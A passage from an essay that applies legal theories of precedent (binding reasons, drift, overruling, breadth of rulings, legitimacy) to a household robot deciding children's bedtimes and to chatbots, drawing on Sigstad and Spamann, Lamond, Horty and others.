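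It is also unclear whether the stated reason produced the answer. When a precedent forces the outcome, an ordinary program computes it from the factors, and anyone can rerun the program. On Thursday the precedents left the choice open, so a language model made it and gave a reason. Jo could test that reason by describing the afternoon to the model again without the thunder. She would have to leave out the program and the precedents, because without thunder the drizzle decision forces a yes whatever the model would answer. If the model still refuses, thunder probably didn't determine its answer.

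Courts have the same problem. *The Binding Force of Law*, a working draft by Sigstad and Spamann, presents an economic model in which judges choose the outcome they prefer on ideological grounds whenever the law permits it. Someone who checked only for consistency would approve all their decisions. Even so, an insincere reason can bind. Once the robot has cited thunder as its reason, Jo can hold it to that reason next time, even if something else led to Thursday's decision.

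### Why follow a decision one thinks is wrong?

A record that passes every check may still rest on a bad precedent. Suppose Jack thinks Jo was wrong to rank a child's age above an unfinished dinner. Why should he follow her decision when Sam, the ten-year-old cousin, asks to stay up?

Endicott, Kristjánsson and Lewis (2023), in *Philosophical Foundations of Precedent*, describe a paradox about precedent. Today's court doesn't need an earlier decision that was correct, because the same reasons still apply, and it shouldn't repeat one that was mistaken, so precedent seems to make no rational difference. Jeremy Bentham called following precedent "acting without reason, to the declared exclusion of reason".

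The usual argument for following precedent is that like cases should be treated alike. Endicott and colleagues point out that this can only be a principle for a particular agent or institution, and that it applies to judges because a legal system treats its courts as one body. By the same argument, Max can complain if Jack treats him worse than Jo treated Emma, but he can't complain that the parents next door are more generous.

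Lamond, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks equality is a weaker reason to follow precedent than people suppose. If Jo was too lenient with Emma, Emma was lucky, but that is no reason to be too lenient with Sam. Equality matters more when the merits don't settle which decision is better. For example, some legal systems let a person who innocently buys stolen goods keep them, while others return them to the original owner. Both people are innocent, and perhaps neither rule is better. But once a court has picked one, the next buyer has a fair claim to the same rule.

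People's expectation that decisions will be followed also does little to justify following them. A supplier who gets one order for stationery in January may hope for another, but the customer hasn't promised one. Lamond argues that such expectations are legitimate only if the institution already has a practice of following its decisions, or has some independent reason to. Expectations that exist only because of the practice can't justify it.

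Predictability is a better answer. Judges make mistakes and disagree, so if each decides afresh, the result depends on which judge hears the case. Following earlier decisions, even some mistaken ones, lets people plan. Endicott and colleagues add that the later court can also be wrong, a possibility left out of the paradox. Jack is certain that Jo misjudged the dinner, but Jo is presumably just as certain that she judged it correctly.

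Lewis (2021) argues in *Precedent and the Rule of Law* that courts always have a reason to follow a precedent that governs the dispute, as a minimum requirement of the rule of law, though other reasons may outweigh it. Lamond concludes that predictability supports a weaker doctrine than the common law's, one that would let lower courts sometimes depart from a higher court's decision if it was clearly immoral. Predictability also matters more when more is at stake. A driver with epilepsy needs to know whether she will keep her licence, whereas Sam can cope with an uncertain bedtime.

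### Whoever decides first

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty justifies precedent as a form of social coordination that lets people with different values live under one shared ordering of reasons. Jack, for example, has a reason to accept Jo's ranking of age and dinner because she will accept his rankings in return. Sigstad and Spamann mention a similar explanation for why judges with opposed politics keep following one another's precedents: each judge gives way in some cases and gains in others.

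Each parent's gain depends on the order of events, as the judges' gains did in the fishing disputes. Suppose Jo ranks a child's age above an unfinished dinner and Jack ranks them the other way round. The first child to ask is nine and has not finished her dinner, and no other factors apply.

| Who hears the first case? | Ranking afterwards | What the other parent must do with the next such child |
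|---|---|---|
| Jo | {dinner unfinished} < {nine or older} | Jack must let the child stay up |
| Jack | {nine or older} < {dinner unfinished} | Jo must send the child to bed |

The children and the parents' values are the same in both rows. Over many cases, the mixture of the parents' rankings can be a decent compromise, but it will favor Jo if Jo sits by a phone all day and Jack works on a roof, because the robot will build most of the ordering from Jo's answers.

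In court, a losing party can appeal, and the higher court usually sits as a panel. The robot could do something similar by treating every new ranking as provisional until both parents have seen it. This would take little extra work, since the record already lists the new rankings, but it only reveals disagreements. If Jo and Jack still disagree about dinner, they need a way to break the tie, such as going with whoever decided first.

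### Drift by small steps

Depending on the order of cases, a group can also move far from where it started through steps that each look harmless. One name for this worry is "legal creep", from the title of Rigoni's chapter in the book edited by Endicott and colleagues.

Sigstad and Spamann give a mathematical account of how this can happen while everyone obeys the law. They describe each case by a list of numbers z. A rule consists of weights w and a threshold c, and the plaintiff wins under it if w·z ≥ c. The law at time t is the set F of all rules that agree with the past decisions still in force. After a decision, the set becomes F ∩ H, where H contains the rules that give the decided outcome on those facts. A judge may reach any outcome that at least one rule in F gives, and her peers penalise her for any other outcome.

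An example with one number shows the effect. Suppose a child may stay up if she has reached some age, and the household has agreed only that this age is between 6 and 14. Jo would choose 8 and Jack would choose 12. A 10-year-old asks Jo, who says yes, which rules out every threshold above 10. Jo then says yes to a 9-year-old and an 8-year-old, but refuses a 7-year-old. The threshold is now above 7 and no higher than 8, so Jack must let 8-year-olds stay up. If the 9-year-old had asked Jack instead, he would have refused, and the threshold would permanently have been above 9 and no higher than 10.

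In this model, the range of open questions can only shrink unless a judge overrules a precedent, so drift slows as decisions accumulate. It slows more gradually when cases have many features, because more precedents are needed to settle them. Sigstad and Spamann illustrate the model with US Supreme Court equal protection cases, but this doesn't test whether judges behave this way.

Another kind of drift happens before any ranking. *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that precedents can spread beyond their original terms because rules are vague at the edges and people tolerate small changes. In the household, the robot might mark a loud clap overhead as thunder, then a distant rumble, then a dark sky, each time because the new case was close to the last one. The program would classify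 every decision as consistent, since it takes the factors as given.

Katharina Stevens argues in *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (2023) that a special kind of slippery slope argument can be strong where precedent operates, though philosophers often treat slippery slope arguments as fallacies. People can also exploit a slope deliberately. In Baker and Biglaiser's economic model, from *A Model of Cause Lawyering* (2014), the more intensely lawyers want to change the law, the more they prefer to ask for a series of small steps. A Supreme Court that faces such lawyers is more likely to lay down doctrine that constrains the lower courts.

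Jo and Jack can set a fixed rule, as that court does, such as that no child under eight stays up on a school night. To catch drift in the factors, the robot can compare each new reading with the descriptions of the earliest cases as well as the latest one. The comparison would show that a dark sky is very different from the storm that kept Max in, though someone still has to decide what counts as thunder.

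### Bad decisions that stay

An early mistake can do lasting damage, because later decisions build on it. Courts can overrule the mistaken decision, disregard it if it was *per incuriam*, or decline to extend it. The common law long held that a husband could not commit rape against his wife. Lamond notes that by the 20th century people increasingly saw this rule as archaic and objectionable, and nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together, but it still applied to the cases it covered.

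Overruling burdens courts, and Sigstad and Spamann model this as a fixed cost for each decision removed. A judge overrules only if the result matters enough to her to justify that cost. They also note that removing an early decision may not be enough, because later decisions that relied on it remain in force.

The reason model has the same feature. Suppose the robot has followed Jo's drizzle decision five times and stored each result as a new case that ranks the rain below a visiting friend. If Jo changes her mind and deletes only her own decision, the five copies still bind the robot. The robot should therefore record which precedent forced each decision, so that it can find the copies and withdraw them too. Not storing forced decisions would also work, unless the parents want to know how often they have relied on a ruling.

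For a machine, removing precedents can be too easy. A developer could delete 10,000 cases in an afternoon, and the next day's decisions would all be consistent with the cases that remained. The machine's owners would have to limit themselves as courts do, for example by requiring a published reason for each deletion, though technically they could ignore those limits at any time.

### Choosing how much to decide

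A decision maker who knows that her stated reason will bind others may choose it in order to bind them. When the robot refused Emma on Thursday, it cited only the thunder, and that settled four open situations. If it had cited both the thunder and the rain, Emma would have had the same answer, but the refusal would have settled only two. A parent who wanted strict rules would prefer the shorter reason.

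Sigstad and Spamann measure the breadth of a ruling by how much of F it removes, as log(volume before / volume after). In the bedtime example, the threshold could be from 6 to 14, a range of eight years. If Jack refuses a ten-year-old, four years of that range remain, so the breadth is log 2. If he could also announce that nobody under 13 may stay up, only one year would remain, and the breadth would be log 8, three times as large. In an extension left for a later draft, broader rulings influence more future cases but run a greater risk of being overruled.

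A court would treat Jack's remark about children under 13 as *obiter dictum*, since only a ten-year-old had asked. In the reason model too, a court can cite only the facts before it, but it can choose which ones. Later courts can narrow a broad reason by reinterpreting the case, but Mullins proved that if they can do so freely, stated reasons add no constraint.

As a stricter safeguard, the household could require the robot to cite every factor on the winning side whenever it decides alone. Its decisions would then bind only as they would under the result model, while Jo's and Jack's would keep the full force of the reason model. The robot would have to ask more often, but it couldn't make a broad rule about thunder by leaving the rain out of its reason.

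Such formal limits may not be the main constraint on judges. Barber (2023) observes in *Why Precedent Works* that lawyers and judges experience precedent as coercive, although its legal rules are often too unspecific to explain this. A program can block the filing of a decision that fails the conflict test, which a judge's colleagues can't do, but it can't supply the restraint that judges show where the rules are vague, for instance over what counts as thunder.

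### Who may set a moral precedent?

A court has authority because a legal system gives it jurisdiction, ranks it among other courts, and lets a legislature change the law it makes. No such arrangement exists for moral questions. Caputo sees the same problem in law and AI, where people have to give decision makers power while keeping them answerable to the public, and where it isn't obvious whose values should guide them when the rules don't settle a case.

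Developers hold the power in practice, since they write the list of factors and can delete any case. They can also correct a dangerous precedent within hours. But they would be legislature, trial court and supreme court at once, with a commercial interest in many of the answers. Building a system doesn't give them the right to decide how other people should weigh honesty against kindness.

An expert panel may judge better, particularly on questions like those the Washington group put to lawyers. But expertise provides only theoretical authority, and binding precedent is supposed to hold even after somebody finds a mistake in the panel's reasoning. A panel would therefore need a further mandate, such as appointment by the people its decisions affect.

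The public has the best claim to legitimacy on questions that affect everyone, but its judgments are hard to turn into precedents. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 don't include reasons, and a majority can be unfair to a minority that has to follow the result. Members of the public would have to hear arguments and explain their judgments, as jurors do when they deliberate in private, though their verdicts don't include those explanations.

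The robot's own past decisions carry the least weight as precedents. Jo and Jack had lent it its only authority over Emma, and its refusal on Thursday came about because both were busy. Still, if the merits were evenly balanced, equality gives the robot some reason to treat Max the same way next time. So its decisions can reasonably bind the robot itself until a parent says otherwise, but they shouldn't bind Jo or Jack, just as the lowest court's decisions don't bind the courts above it.

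In a household, the parents can have the final say because the decisions mostly concern their own children. But a chatbot serves millions of people, who can reasonably complain to one company if the chatbot treats like cases differently. One body therefore has to settle disagreements among people who, unlike Jo and Jack, never agreed to respect each other's decisions.

Some people would reject the search for such a body because they think ethics has no binding precedents. Lamond describes three ways to answer an analogy in ordinary moral argument: accept it, point out a relevant difference, or conclude that the earlier judgment was mistaken. Under binding precedent, only someone with the power to overrule can give the third answer. In *Partnering with the Dead to Govern the Unborn*, Heidi Hurd, a legal philosopher sceptical of precedent, examines the defences of tradition she finds in Edmund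 Burke and argues that each has some philosophical drawback.

The sceptics are right that Jo can't make an unfinished dinner morally unimportant by deciding Emma's case. If it is wrong to let Sam stay up, her ruling doesn't make it right. But the ruling can settle which of two disagreeing parents a robot should follow tonight, and people need that settled even if one parent is mistaken. A system built on precedent can address the sceptics' concern by recording Jack's objection when the robot overrides it, and by asking both parents to review the ranking when objections accumulate. It should also allow exceptions to precedent where the harm is serious. A parent who sees that the drizzle decision is about to send a child into danger should be able to stop the robot at once and look for the distinguishing factor afterwards.
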